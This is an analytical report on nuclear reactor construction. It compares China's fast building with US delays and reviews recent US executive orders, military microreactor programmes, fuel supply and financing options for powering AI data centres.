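Cheap credit lets a company afford more reactors, but it doesn't speed up construction. If anything, it weakens the incentive to hurry, since a four-year delay adds only 8 percentage points at the lower rate, compared with 28 at the higher one.

State finance is also common worldwide. Governments finance most nuclear investment through utilities they own, according to the IEA's *The Path to a New Era for Nuclear Energy* (2025). China also offers tax rebates. Nye reports that these account for about 10% of net profit at representative nuclear companies, though the government has changed the scheme for projects approved since November 2025. A national fund takes over much of the risk of dealing with spent fuel in return for a share of each plant's revenue,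 starting in its sixth year of operation.

Stable electricity prices used to help China build reactors, but prices have become less stable. CGN sold 56% of its output at market prices in the first half of 2025, and its profit fell by 16%, according to Guo's *China's Biggest Nuclear Power Firms See First-Half Profits Drop*. A year later, CGN's profit was roughly flat, while that of CNNC's listed subsidiary fell by 36%, partly because of lower prices and more maintenance, according to Sxcoal's *China National Nuclear Power H1 net profit falls 36% YoY*. The State Council still approved eight more reactors that July, so it either expects prices to recover or is willing to build even if they don't. A private American utility would find it hard to build without expecting prices to recover.

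Private investors now take part as well. Their stake at the San'ao plant rises from 2% in the first phase to 30% in the third, and a manager there told Yicai Global that private money had become a condition for approving some projects.

State ownership may help construction more through organisation than through money. A Chinese state group often owns the plant, designs the reactor and manages construction, so its divisions have less reason to sue each other when design drawings are late. Some American evidence supports this. Among 67 reactors in a government study cited by Forsyth and colleagues, those whose owners managed construction cost 35% less per kilowatt. But an earlier study found higher costs at six plants that utilities both designed and built, so the benefit probably depends on how well the owner does the work.

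### Low wages and night shifts

A Chinese nuclear construction worker earns about $12,000 a year and an American one about $80,000, according to the Breakthrough Institute. This difference explains only part of the cost gap. Vogtle had about 9,000 workers at its peak. Paying that many people American wages instead of Chinese ones for ten years would cost about $6 billion more, roughly a quarter of the difference in cost between Vogtle and Sanmen. Doubling that to allow for benefits and contractors' margins would still leave about half the gap unexplained. Lower wages in Chinese factories and engineering offices must explain some of the rest.

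Low wages speed up construction indirectly, by making it affordable to run a site around the clock. Night shifts are normal in China, especially just after first concrete. At Tianwan in 2023, 900 workers stayed through the Chinese New Year holiday to lift the dome into place on time.

American companies can run night shifts too, but they have to pay more for them and follow stricter rules on hours. Longer hours also help only if the drawings and materials are ready. A second shift would mostly add idle time at a site where workers already spend most of the day waiting.

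### Planning without much opposition

Central planning shortens the period before the first concrete is poured. Provincial governments often secure land, water rights and permission to relocate residents before Beijing approves a reactor. The Breakthrough Institute counted 30 reactors under construction in China and found that 19 had started within a couple of weeks of their final permission, compared with 13 months for Vogtle 3 in the United States.

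Opponents in China can do little to slow a project. Protests stopped nuclear projects at Jiangmen in 2013 and Lianyungang in 2016, but these were fuel-processing plants, not reactors. Nye writes that tighter social control has since prevented large protests, and that citizens have few legal means to challenge a project. This harms residents who would lose their homes, and figures for construction time don't measure that harm.

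Local opposition explains little of the recent gap in construction time. It badly delayed some American plants in the 1980s, including Seabrook, but it isn't among the main causes of delay that Shirvan lists for Vogtle.

### What could another country copy?

The American Nuclear Society's *“Whole-of-government” approach suggested for U.S. nuclear to compete with China* quotes the industry analyst Kenneth Luongo as saying that China has no "secret sauce" beyond state finance, a state-supported supply chain and a commitment to build. Those factors roughly explain how many reactors China builds, but they leave out most of what happens on a construction site.

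| Cause | What it mainly improves | Could another country copy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Finished designs with few changes | Construction time | Yes, starting with its next reactor |
| Steady orders | Build rate and construction time | Yes, if someone commits to buying for a decade or more |
| Experienced crews and suppliers | Construction time | Yes, but the first few reactors will be slow |
| Domestic parts | Cost | Partly, if it orders enough reactors to keep factories busy |
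| Cheap credit | Build rate and cost | Partly, through government loans |
| Night shifts and long hours | Construction time | Partly, at higher wages |
| Low wages | Cost | No, if it is a rich country |
| Planning that opponents can't challenge | Time before first concrete | No, if it is a democracy with independent courts |

The first three rows cover most of what makes construction fast, which is encouraging for other countries. Getting started is hard because utilities want experienced crews before they order a reactor, but crews gain that experience only by building reactors. China got past this by accepting expensive early projects and continuing to build.

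South Korea's experience suggests that a country can do much the same without China's political system. It also began with imported reactors and gradually made more of the parts itself, and Liu and colleagues report that its costs fell. The Korean cost data come from earlier research, and Liu, who doesn't read Korean, couldn't check them.

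## Can defence and energy-department powers put reactors at AI sites sooner?

These powers have sped up test reactors, but they probably won't bring much nuclear power to an AI site before the 2030s. Since President Trump signed two executive orders in May 2025, at least five small reactors have reached criticality with the Energy Department's permission instead of an NRC licence. None supplies electricity to a customer. The AI data centres that the department plans on its own land in Kentucky and South Carolina will run on natural gas at first.

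### Who can approve a reactor besides the NRC?

Copying China's experienced crews and steady orders would take years. Changing who approves a reactor takes only a signature, at least for some reactors.

Private companies normally need an NRC licence to build and run a reactor. Under a 1974 law, the government's own demonstration reactors need one too if they feed a utility's grid or run "for the purpose of demonstrating the suitability for commercial application" of a design. The Energy Department can approve other research reactors without the NRC. In Executive Order 14301, *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (2025), Trump extended this exception to start-ups. He found that advanced reactors count as research if the department has "sufficient control" over them and they don't produce "commercial electric power". A company can meet the first condition by signing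 a contract with the department, even if it builds on private land.

The armed forces have a separate exemption for reactors that serve military purposes. In Order 14299, Trump told the Army to have a reactor running on a domestic base by 30 September 2028, with the Army itself as the regulator.

In Order 14299, Trump also told the energy secretary to start designating AI data centres at the department's sites as critical defence facilities, where appropriate, according to the Federal Register. The power plants that serve them, nuclear or not, would count as defence infrastructure. That category comes from a law on protecting the grid in emergencies, so the label alone doesn't exempt a reactor from licensing. Trump also told the secretary to use "all available legal authorities" to approve privately funded reactors on department land to power AI. The goal is to have the first operating within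 30 months, by late November 2027, but the order sets no minimum output. Both orders also push for shorter environmental reviews.

Order 14299 calls for private reactors to power AI, but the legal reasoning in Order 14301 covers only reactors that don't sell power. A reactor that runs a national laboratory's own supercomputer might not need an NRC licence, but one that sells electricity to Amazon or Google very probably does, even on federal land. The exception is therefore least useful to the private AI sites with the largest power needs.

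The reasoning could also fail in court, because a president can't change a law by executive order. Trump argues that tests at this stage only establish "fundamental technological viability". But the companies are open about their commercial aims. Deep Fission, a start-up that wants to lower reactors into mile-deep boreholes, intends its test reactor to become a commercial plant with an NRC licence. A judge could reasonably decide that such a test demonstrates commercial suitability. Trump's argument is more convincing for a brief experiment than for a test that runs for a year at full power.

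### Four reactors by the Fourth of July

Order 14301 created the Reactor Pilot Program and required the energy secretary to approve at least three reactors, with the goal of making each one critical by 4 July 2026. In August 2025 the energy department chose 11 projects, according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones* (2026). The companies behind them include Antares, Valar Atomics, Aalo Atomics, Oklo and Deep Fission.

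| Reactor | Company | First criticality in 2026 | Power level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark-0 | Antares | 4 June | Zero power |
| Ward 250 | Valar Atomics | June | Zero power |
| Unity | Deployable Energy | 30 June | Zero power |
| Aalo-X | Aalo Atomics | 4 July | Zero power |
| Groves | Oklo | By 6 August | Low power |

The Department of Energy (2026) celebrated four successes by the deadline, but one of them, Unity, wasn't among the original 11 projects. The Department of Energy (2026) had announced a few days earlier that Unity came through a successor programme, the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad. Without Unity, the pilot programme would still have reached its goal of three, but only in the early hours of 4 July.

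Groves is a test reactor for making medical and industrial isotopes, not a prototype power plant. Thirteen more projects joined the Launch Pad in August, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *NRIC selects new Nuclear Energy Launch Pad participants to boost nuclear energy* (2026).

The companies moved quickly. Antares announced in late January that the department had approved its preliminary safety analysis, and Mark-0 reached criticality just over four months later. Aalo took eight months from breaking ground to criticality. Its president, Yasir Arafat, said the programme proved that "America can execute again".

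Order 14301 called for pilot reactors outside the national laboratories, yet Mark-0, Unity and Aalo-X all went critical at Idaho National Laboratory. The laboratory already had guards, nuclear engineers and an isolated site, which probably saved much time. A data-centre company in a Dallas suburb couldn't count on having these. Oklo's Groves, on private land in Texas, is better evidence that a company can start on undeveloped land.

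### Why a critical reactor isn't a power plant

In a zero-power test, the chain reaction sustains itself while releasing almost no energy. Patel (2026) reported in *Antares Mark-0 Becomes First Advanced Nuclear Reactor to Achieve Criticality* that John Wagner, the director of Idaho National Laboratory, wrote after the Mark-0 test, "This is not electricity generation". Wagner called the test the validation that "every subsequent step depends on".

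The test checks whether the fuel, its arrangement and the controls behave as the designers calculated. Because the core stays cool, the test can't show whether the cooling system and turbine work, or how the fuel holds up after years of heat and radiation. Very little radioactive waste builds up, so the company learns almost nothing about maintaining a reactor that has run for a long time.

Antares plans to generate electricity from a test reactor in 2027 and to send its first production units to military bases in 2028, according to Power Magazine's *The Janus Five*. To sell power to a private AI company, Antares would also need an NRC licence, a steady supply of fuel and an operating record that satisfies lenders. Its R1 reactor is meant to produce between 100 kW and 1 MW. Amazon's New Carlisle campus would need more than 1,200 of them, even at 1 MW each.

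Enrico Fermi's team achieved the first criticality in Chicago in 1942, at about half a watt. The first American reactor to supply a commercial grid for an extended period was an Army reactor at Fort Belvoir, Virginia, completed in 1957 (McDermott and Daly, 2026, *Army to build microreactors at 5 bases*). The slow part has always been getting from criticality to supplying power, though today's start-ups should need much less than 15 years for it, because engineers know far more now and the government mostly wanted bombs for the first few of those years.

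Radiant, another start-up, has shipped its 1 MW Kaleidos reactor to the Idaho laboratory for a long test at full power, with the same design and fuel that it plans to sell. A buyer would probably learn more from a good result there than from all five criticalities.

### Reusing the results at the NRC

The October 2026 rule lets a company applying to the NRC for a commercial licence reuse data from tests done under the Energy Department or the Army. Trump had asked for a faster route like this, with NRC staff concentrating on the risks that commercial use adds instead of repeating another department's review.

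Suppose the Army approves a microreactor and runs it for two years, and the company then wants to install ten at a data centre. NRC staff could accept the Army's measurements of how the reactor heats up and shuts down, and focus on what is new, such as the site, the neighbours and the effect of an accident in one unit on the other nine.

The rule can shorten the NRC's review only for the parts of a design that earlier tests covered. After a zero-power test, NRC staff would still have to review the cooling system from the beginning. Radiant could gain much more after its full-power run.

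BWXT, a long-established maker of reactor components, plans to use its Army work to its advantage. Power Magazine reports that the company is preparing to apply for an NRC licence to manufacture its microreactor and hopes the review will take less than 24 months. That isn't obviously faster than the normal route, since the NRC reviewed this year's three construction permits in 14 to 22 months. A manufacturing licence could still save time later, because it would settle much of the review for every reactor of that design.

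### Janus and the Army's bases

In August 2026 the Army chose five companies for its Janus programme, which will place small reactors on military bases. The Army expects more than 20 in total. The U.S. Army's *Army reaches agreement with private industry for nuclear micro-reactors* (2026) puts the budget at up to $2.2 billion over fiscal years 2027 to 2031. The companies will own and run the reactors, and the Army will pay them as they reach technical milestones. The sizes and dates below come from Power Magazine.

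| Base | Company | Planned reactors | First operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Benning, Georgia | Radiant | Three of 1 MW | 2028 |
| Fort Bragg, North Carolina | Antares | Three of 0.1 to 1 MW | 2028 |
| Fort Campbell, Kentucky | BWXT | One of 20 MW | Early 2030s |
| Fort Hood, Texas | General Atomics | About 5 MW, possibly up to 20 MW | Not announced |
| Fort Drum, New York | Westinghouse | Not announced; the standard design produces up to 5 MW | Not announced |

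Radiant's contract covers another 12 reactors for other bases by 2030. If the Fort Hood and Fort Drum reactors each produce 5 MW, the whole programme would total about 48 MW, or about 4% of the New Carlisle campus's peak demand.

The reactors are also expensive. Radiant could receive up to $750 million for its 15 units, or $50,000 per kilowatt, more than three times what Vogtle cost. Some of that money pays for development, so later units should be cheaper. But the Army expects private investors to provide most of the programme's funding, so the government's share may understate the full cost.

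Jeff Waksman, a senior Army official, expects at least one reactor to run by the September 2028 deadline but said the five companies "definitely will not" all manage it, according to Breaking Defense's *Army taps 5 vendors to move forward with nuclear microreactor prototypes* (2026). Even one is uncertain, because BWXT has been working since 2020 on Project Pele, a 1.5 MW reactor for the defence department, and expects first power in 2028 at the earliest. Pele doesn't need a commercial NRC licence either, so commercial licensing doesn't explain most of those eight years.

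The Air Force is running a similar programme through the NRC. It chose Radiant, Antares and Westinghouse in April 2026 and wants at least one installation of 3 to 10 MW by 2030, according to Nuclear News' *Air Force selects three microreactor developers for ANPI* (2026). Radiant and Antares hope to deliver reactors to both services in 2028. Comparing the two programmes will be close to a fair test of the two routes, because the same companies will build similar reactors under different regulators. If the Air Force's reactors start up at about the same time as the Army's, avoiding the NRC will have saved very little time.

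The main purpose of Janus is to replace the diesel generators that back up essential equipment on Army bases, which will stay on the grid. Any benefit to AI companies would come later, if the Army's orders help manufacturers build reactors they can also sell to data centres.

### Federal land, powered by gas

The Energy Department owns a lot of land with power lines and water, much of it left over from making nuclear weapons. In April 2025 it identified 16 sites where companies might build AI data centres quickly, then chose four to offer first: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina.

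Paducah has the most detailed public plan, but the plan doesn't include a reactor. The investment firm Brookfield would build a 1.8 GW AI campus there, and NextEra Energy would supply it with 2 GW of new gas plants and up to 2.6 GW of batteries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). The department expects construction to finish in 2031, but state regulators still have to approve the power agreement.

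In July the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency chose the engineering company Amentum to negotiate a lease at Savannah River for a 1 GW data centre with 2 GW of generation on site. Gas would come first and advanced reactors later, as World Nuclear News reported in *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). Neither side seems to have named a reactor design or a date.

The Energy Department received proposals for Oak Ridge but has turned them down for now, Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. It is concentrating on signing leases at Paducah and at Portsmouth in Ohio, where in March it announced a project similar to Paducah's, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026).

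So federal land may well get data centres built sooner, but so far it has mostly helped gas power. Waksman said that gas was also the most likely short-term way to power Fort Campbell, the Army base due to get BWXT's reactor in the early 2030s.

### Should the Energy Department judge reactors it promotes?

Until the 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Critics argued that no agency could do both jobs honestly, and in the 1974 law Congress broke up the commission and created the NRC. Order 14301 partly restores the old arrangement. The energy secretary appoints a team for each project, and every member reports directly to the secretary. The team includes people with the power to approve or oppose the application, but it must also help the applicant. An engineer who asked for another month of analysis in June 2026 would have been delaying a goal set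 by the president.

Supporters see the single chain of command as the main advantage. A start-up deals with one team that can settle disagreements in days, and it gets real measurements years earlier. Radiant points out that 15 reactors running for one year would give it 15 years of operating data. The Army's orders also give companies a customer that cares about more than price, which they need because the first units of a new reactor will be expensive.

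They can also point out that the department has plenty of experience. By Wagner's count, Mark-0 was the 53rd reactor at the Idaho site since 1951. The department's approval process resembles the NRC's. It starts with an agreement on the safety approach, followed by a preliminary safety analysis and then a final one. The reactors are small, which limits how much radioactive material an accident could release, and Waksman says they will shut down safely if something fails.

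Small reactors can still kill people. In 1961, an Army reactor at the Idaho site called SL-1, which produced less than 1 MW of electricity, surged out of control during maintenance and killed three military operators. Modern designs should prevent that kind of accident, and the best new fuels also retain radioactive material at very high temperatures.

The department's review is probably good enough for a zero-power test in the Idaho desert. The objection is much stronger for reactors that run for years on bases where tens of thousands of people live and work. It is stronger still if the NRC relies on another department's review when it licenses the same design for sale, because a mistake in that review could affect every unit sold. Publishing the safety analyses, or asking outside experts to check them, would answer much of this criticism with little delay to construction.

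### Where will the fuel come from?

Ordinary reactors use uranium enriched to no more than about 5% uranium-235, the type of atom that splits easily. Many advanced reactors need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which is enriched to between 5% and 20%. The richer fuel lets designers make a core smaller and run it for longer. At least four of the five Janus companies also plan to use TRISO fuel, tiny uranium grains sealed in layers of carbon and ceramic.

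HALEU is scarce. Russia was long the only commercial supplier, and the United States banned most Russian uranium imports in 2024, with temporary exceptions. Centrus, the first American company to produce HALEU under the government's new programme, had made only about a tonne by mid-2025. Novelly (2026) noted in *Army selects 5 companies to build nuclear microreactors on bases* that the Army announced its plans during an enrichment shortage.

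In Order 14299, Trump told the energy secretary to release at least 20 tonnes of enriched uranium from government stocks to private reactors that the department authorises on its own sites, for AI and other uses. That amount could fuel many microreactors, but it wouldn't power a large AI site for long. If each tonne released 100 gigawatt-days of heat, about twice as much as ordinary fuel does, and a third of that became electricity, 20 tonnes could run the New Carlisle campus at peak demand for about a year and a half. Some larger advanced reactors would get more energy from each tonne, and many microreactors would get less. The government also has to keep enough enriched uranium for weapons and naval reactors, which limits how much it can add to the reserve.

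Turning enriched uranium into TRISO fuel is a separate bottleneck. Radiant has a contract with the manufacturer Standard Nuclear that runs to 2031. Antares has ordered one tonne of fuel from the same company and can buy up to seven more by 2035. BWXT makes its own fuel, is spending more than $25 million to double its output, and hopes to build a much larger factory in Wyoming. These contracts should be enough for the first few military reactors, but they don't increase the supply of enriched uranium.

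The Energy Department also wants to modernise the country's fuel industry at new "nuclear lifecycle" campuses. In December 2026 it chose Utah, Oklahoma and Tennessee to go forward as possible hosts (Erblat and Merzbach, 2026, *Utah, Oklahoma, Tennessee chosen to host new nuclear campus*). The campuses don't yet have confirmed sites, so they are unlikely to help the reactors due in 2028.

Some reactors avoid the shortage by using ordinary fuel. The AP1000 already uses it, and Deep Fission plans to use it in its 15 MW reactors. But an AP1000 still needs NRC approval, and someone has to agree to pay for more than a gigawatt of new capacity before construction starts.

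## What can governments do about money, orders and supply chains?

Governments can lend money, order parts in bulk, insure owners against overruns or buy reactors themselves. Since May 2025 the US government has announced loans and investments worth more than $300 billion for new reactors. Much of that would pay for the same ten or so plants, and nearly all of it is still conditional. By early December 2026 no builder had poured the first concrete for any of those plants.

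### Why leave a licensed reactor unbuilt?

The first company to resume building reactors pays to train welders, find errors in the drawings and get factories working, and other companies then benefit without sharing the cost. If Shirvan is right that the next pair of AP1000s will cost much less than Vogtle, the pair after that should be cheaper still, so every utility has a good reason to wait for another to build first.

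The possible loss is also enormous for a single company. Vogtle's cost rose by at least $18 billion. Southern Company, which owns Georgia Power, is one of the largest American utilities and could absorb its share. SCANA, the main owner of V.C. Summer, was much smaller, and a competitor bought it soon after the project failed.

Suppliers have a similar problem. Only a limited number of heavy engineering plants can make the largest forgings and castings, according to World Nuclear News' *US federal loan to jumpstart AP1000 reactor supply chain* (2026). The pressure vessels at Vogtle came from South Korea because no American forge could make pieces that big. A company would need assured orders for ten or twenty vessels before building such a forge.

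A sales forecast can't assure a supplier that orders will come. Cameco, the Canadian uranium company that owns 49% of Westinghouse, counts "up to 91 AP1000 reactor opportunities" worldwide in its *Quarterly Report* (2026), but no bank would finance a forge based on potential orders. Utilities want a reliable price before they order, which suppliers can't offer until they have orders.

### What a four-year delay costs

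A hypothetical AP1000 has an overnight cost of $9 billion, close to Shirvan's estimate. Its owner spends the money evenly over six years and pays 7% a year for it, including both loan interest and shareholders' returns.

| What happens | Cost when the plant opens |
|---|---|
| Construction takes six years, as planned | $11.1 billion |
| Crews work slowly throughout and take ten years | $12.9 billion |
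| Crews finish in six years, but a fault keeps the plant shut for four more | $14.6 billion |
| The same, with $500 million a year for staff and repairs | $16.8 billion |

A delay at the end of construction costs nearly twice as much in interest as slow work throughout, because the owner has already borrowed the whole $9 billion. In the first year of such a delay, interest alone comes to about $2 million a day.

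The Breakthrough Institute says that borrowing costs can reach two-thirds of a project's total at a 9% cost of capital. That figure must include returns the owner pays after the plant opens, because interest during ten years of construction at that rate would be only about 37% of the total.

### The $17.5 billion loans

On 23 May 2025, the day he ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules, President Trump also signed Executive Order 14302, *Reinvigorating the Nuclear Industrial Base*. It set a goal of having ten new large reactors "with complete designs" under construction by 2030. Requiring complete designs is sensible, because starting Vogtle with an unfinished design contributed to its delays and cost overruns. But an executive order can't provide new money, and this one didn't require any company to build.

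The main attempt to pay for the goal came thirteen months later, when the U.S. Department of Energy offered up to $17.5 billion in loans to buy long-lead items for ten AP1000s at five sites (*Department of Energy Announces American Nuclear Supply Chain Loans*, 2026). The offer is a conditional commitment, meaning that the department intends to lend once the borrowers meet its technical, legal, environmental and financial conditions.

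At each site, Westinghouse and a utility or energy company would each put $500 million into a new jointly owned company. The department would then lend the company up to $3.5 billion, and the company would buy the parts for two reactors at a fixed price. When Westinghouse's partner makes its final decision to build, the company would sell the parts and repay the loan from the proceeds, according to Cameco's *US Department of Energy to Jumpstart Nuclear Supply Chain*.

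The Associated Press noted that these are not construction loans. The $4.5 billion available for each site is about $2,000 per kilowatt, roughly a quarter of what Shirvan expects the next AP1000s to cost. Owners would still have to raise nearly $70 billion for the ten reactors, before interest.

Ordering equipment early could plausibly save three years at best, but slow construction would eliminate most of that saving. Chinese crews install a CAP1000's pressure vessel about 18 months after first concrete, and one Chinese manufacturer has needed nearly 50 months to deliver its equipment. If an American owner ordered on the day of first concrete and everything else went at Chinese speed, crews would wait about 32 months for the vessel. Vogtle's builders installed the first vessel in late 2016, about 44 months after first concrete. At their pace, the same late order would have delayed installation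 by only about six months.

The loans address only some of Vogtle's problems. Shirvan estimates that supply problems delayed the plant less than half as long as inexperienced workers or licence amendments did.

Taxpayers have some protection if a partner decides not to build. The joint company would own the parts, and the $1 billion from its owners would absorb the first losses. The government would lose money only if the parts sold for less than 78% of their cost. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the loans "very, very low risk to the American taxpayers".

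He is probably right about a single cancellation, since another AP1000 owner could use the parts. But if data centres needed less power than expected, most of the five partners might pull out together, leaving hardly any buyers for ten sets of reactor parts.

### Money from Westinghouse's owners, Japan and South Korea

In October 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to a partnership with Cameco and Brookfield, Westinghouse's two owners, to build at least $80 billion of Westinghouse reactors in the United States. Cameco expects the reactors to supply the grid, including "data center and compute capacity". The government would arrange finance and help with permits. Once the government had made a final investment decision and signed contracts for the full $80 billion, it would receive 20% of what Westinghouse pays its owners above $17.5 billion. It could also require Westinghouse to sell shares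 to the public if the company looked likely to be worth $30 billion or more by January 2029.

That month the White House also published a list of projects that Japan might fund under its $550 billion trade deal with the United States. The list included up to $100 billion for AP1000s and small reactors from Westinghouse, with parts from Japanese companies such as Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, Toshiba and IHI. The $100 billion probably overlaps with the $80 billion, because the partnership needs investors and Japan has to find projects to fund.

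South Korea's offer is more specific. The framework, announced on 30 September 2026, covers six AP1000s and two APR1400s, a larger Korean design, for $120 billion. *USA, South Korea targeting six AP1000 and two APR1400 units* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that $100 billion would cover overnight costs and $20 billion would be a reserve for overruns. The two governments also agreed to cooperate on a $10 billion advance by the end of the year, mainly for long-lead items. Cameco says the reactors would be built on federal sites, starting with two AP1000s.

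The $100 billion is about $10,600 per kilowatt, which is higher than Shirvan's $8,300 but well below Vogtle's $15,000 in 2024 dollars. If the eight reactors cost as much per kilowatt as Vogtle, the total would be about $140 billion, and the reserve would cover only half of the overrun.

The negotiators had disagreed only a month earlier about which design to build and who would run the project, as Chen (2026) reported in *South Korea, US clash over reactor choice in US$350B nuclear deal*. Including both designs looks like a compromise. It would give Korean engineers two reactors they know how to build, but a small fleet would then need two sets of drawings and spare parts.

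Tax credits are the one large subsidy already in law. The owner of a new reactor can claim at least 30% of its cost, or a payment for each unit of electricity it generates. The 2025 tax law kept the full credits for reactors that start construction by the end of 2033. The 30% credit is based on the actual cost, so it also partly insures the owner against overruns. If a pair of reactors budgeted at $18 billion costs $30 billion, the Treasury pays $3.6 billion of the difference. But the owner normally has to finish the plant to get the money.

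### What has been signed, funded or begun?

| Measure | Announced | Amount | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14302 | May 2025 | None of its own | No large reactor under construction |
| Partnership with Westinghouse's owners | October 2025 | At least $80 billion | Cameco was still discussing it in June |
| Japanese investment in Westinghouse reactors | October 2025 | Up to $100 billion | No AP1000 seems to have been funded |
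| Supply chain loans | June 2026 | Up to $17.5 billion | Conditional, with no sites announced |
| South Korean framework | September 2026 | $120 billion | Non-binding, with no sites announced |

The figures in the third column can't simply be added up, because they may count the same reactors more than once. The Commerce Department says the eight reactors in the Korean framework would count towards the same goal of ten, and the Energy Department says the same of the reactors its loans would support.

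Seven possible partners have signed letters of intent with Westinghouse, and each has a site in mind. The Energy Department declined to name them. Walton (2026) reports in *DOE offers $17.5B in loans to help build 10 large nuclear reactors* that the research firm Capstone thinks Dominion, DTE, WEC, PSEG and Entergy are among the utilities well placed to benefit. Westinghouse still describes the loan as a conditional commitment in *A Partnership to Accelerate Deployment*. The Korean framework is also non-binding, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Korean government is negotiating to fund Westinghouse nuclear plants in the U.S* (2026).

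The gas plant in the same Korean package is much further along. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists a Texas site, an operator, a price of $22.3 billion for 6.5 GW and a first opening date of 2029. Investors seem to find it much easier to commit to gas than to reactors.

Some factory work has begun. In November, Westinghouse hired BWXT to make demonstration pieces of AP1000 steam generators in Ontario and of the reactor vessel's internal structures in Pennsylvania, according to World Nuclear News' *Westinghouse to qualify BWXT for AP1000 component manufacture* (2026). If the pieces pass, BWXT can compete for real orders. BWXT has also spent about $56 million expanding the Ontario factory.

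Poland, which has never had a nuclear power plant, has already gone further with the AP1000. Its state-owned nuclear company agreed the main commercial terms with Westinghouse and Bechtel in September (Proctor, *Bechtel-Westinghouse Group, PEJ Agree on Terms for Poland's First Nuclear Power Plant*, 2026). In October it told Westinghouse to start ordering long-lead items, and within a week Westinghouse had placed conditional orders for modules with four Polish companies (World Nuclear News, *Westinghouse places initial orders for Polish plant*, 2026). Poland had a state-backed buyer that had already chosen its site, which the American plan lacks.

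### Should the government insure owners against overruns?

Insurance against cost overruns directly addresses utilities' fear of being the first to order. The EFI Foundation, led by former energy secretary Ernest Moniz, proposed a version for small reactors in 2023. Kozeracki and colleagues listed such insurance among their options for getting utilities to order. Senator Jim Risch has introduced a bill to cover some overruns on early projects.

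Suppose the government paid half of any costs beyond 20% over budget. For the pair of reactors whose cost rose from $18 billion to $30 billion, the owner would pay the first $3.6 billion of the overrun and half of the remaining $8.4 billion. The government would pay the other $4.2 billion. If all five sites had overruns that large, it would pay $21 billion.

Nobody has tested this on a large American reactor. In 2005 Congress offered insurance to the owners of the next six reactors, but only against delays caused by regulators or lawsuits. The insurance didn't cover Vogtle's biggest problems, and no owner seems ever to have collected on it.

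Insurance would probably get more reactors started, but it could make each one slower to build, because an insured owner has less reason to watch its designers and managers closely. A large deductible reduces this problem by leaving the owner to bear part of any loss.

The Breakthrough Institute proposes rewarding speed instead of paying for delay, through a loan whose interest rate falls each time the builder reaches a milestone on schedule. This might tempt a builder to declare work finished when it isn't, so an independent engineer would have to check each milestone. A lower interest rate also does little for an owner who mainly fears an $18 billion overrun.

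### Should it build the reactors itself?

A government that owns a reactor can take a loss that would ruin a utility. In late 2025 Carl Coe, the Energy Department's chief of staff, suggested that the federal government could own up to ten large reactors paid for with Japanese money. New York has gone further, with Governor Kathy Hochul telling the state's public power company in 2025 to develop at least 1 GW of new nuclear capacity.

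Public ownership solves the problem of finding a first buyer, as Poland shows, but the evidence that it speeds up construction is weak. Flamanville 3 was long delayed despite state control. In Washington State, a group of public utilities started five reactors at once in the 1970s, finished only one, and defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds. The group had public money and a large order, but its managers had never built a reactor.

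A federal builder would therefore need to hire experienced managers first and keep them from one project to the next. Keeping them could be its main advantage, because a public builder with ten reactors to build has a reason to retain its construction team, while a private utility has none once it has built its two.

### Pooled orders and government customers

If several utilities ordered the same reactor together, they could share the cost of the first one's mistakes, and suppliers would have a reason to expand. Kozeracki and colleagues thought that five to ten firm orders for one design would be enough to get the industry building. The Energy Department's bulk purchase does some of this, but it pools only the parts, so each partner would still bear its own construction risk.

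American utilities tried pooling orders in the 1970s, when a group of them agreed to buy copies of one standard Westinghouse plant. They completed two, Callaway in Missouri and Wolf Creek in Kansas, and cancelled the rest when electricity demand slowed. A pool needs penalties for leaving, because otherwise buyers can drop out after suppliers have started to rely on their orders.

A single buyer can keep an order for several reactors intact more easily than a group of buyers can. The United Arab Emirates ordered four APR1400 reactors for its Barakah plant and received all four. Each still took more than eight years to build, partly because the new operator needed longer to get ready. Construction of the four overlapped, so the country gained more than 5 GW in under 12 years. Barakah suggests that a firm group order increases how quickly a country adds reactors more than it shortens the time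 needed to build each one.

Long purchase contracts would help with a different risk, that nobody will buy the power at a price that repays the loans. The Breakthrough Institute wants the government to create demand by committing to buy electricity for many years. Federal agencies outside the military can generally sign power contracts for no more than ten years, less time than it took to build Vogtle. In 2018 Senator Lisa Murkowski proposed raising the limit to 40 years, but that provision never became law.

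Federal computing alone uses too little electricity to justify a large reactor. One of the government's biggest supercomputers draws about 30 MW, and a single AP1000 could power more than 35 machines of that size. A government contract makes more sense for small reactors, or as one of several contracts for a large reactor's power. A fixed electricity price also doesn't protect the owner from cost overruns, because the owner receives the same price even if the plant costs twice as much as planned.

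### Charging customers before the plant runs

Utilities normally start charging customers for a plant when it opens. Some states let them collect financing costs, and sometimes other costs, during construction. Georgia did this for Vogtle, and in 2025 North Carolina made it easier for new plants. Congress can't easily require states to allow this, because states regulate what most utilities charge.

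Charging customers for interest each year, before the plant runs, reduces compound interest. In the worked example, the owner of the finished plant that sat idle for four years would owe about $5.5 billion in interest, while customers paying each year would have paid about $4.4 billion. But customers would have paid years earlier, when they could have used the money for something else, so much of the saving isn't real. The utility benefits more, because it gets cash early and can borrow more cheaply.

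A South Carolina law let utilities charge customers for reactors still under construction. Customers had paid about $2 billion towards V.C. Summer by the time its owners abandoned it, and they got no electricity in return. The state later repealed the law. Early charges also weaken the pressure to finish, since the owner collects the money even if the plant is never completed. Britain is now trying a stricter version at Sizewell C, where a regulator sets what the owner may collect, but it is much too early in construction to judge the results.

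### Forges, factories and welders

The United States could pay for its own heavy forge. The Breakthrough Institute favours subsidies for domestic suppliers but warns that restrictions on imported components could slow the industry. For the first ten reactors, imports look like the better choice, because a new American forge would need years to qualify its work and China's experience suggests that making parts at home cuts costs more than construction time.

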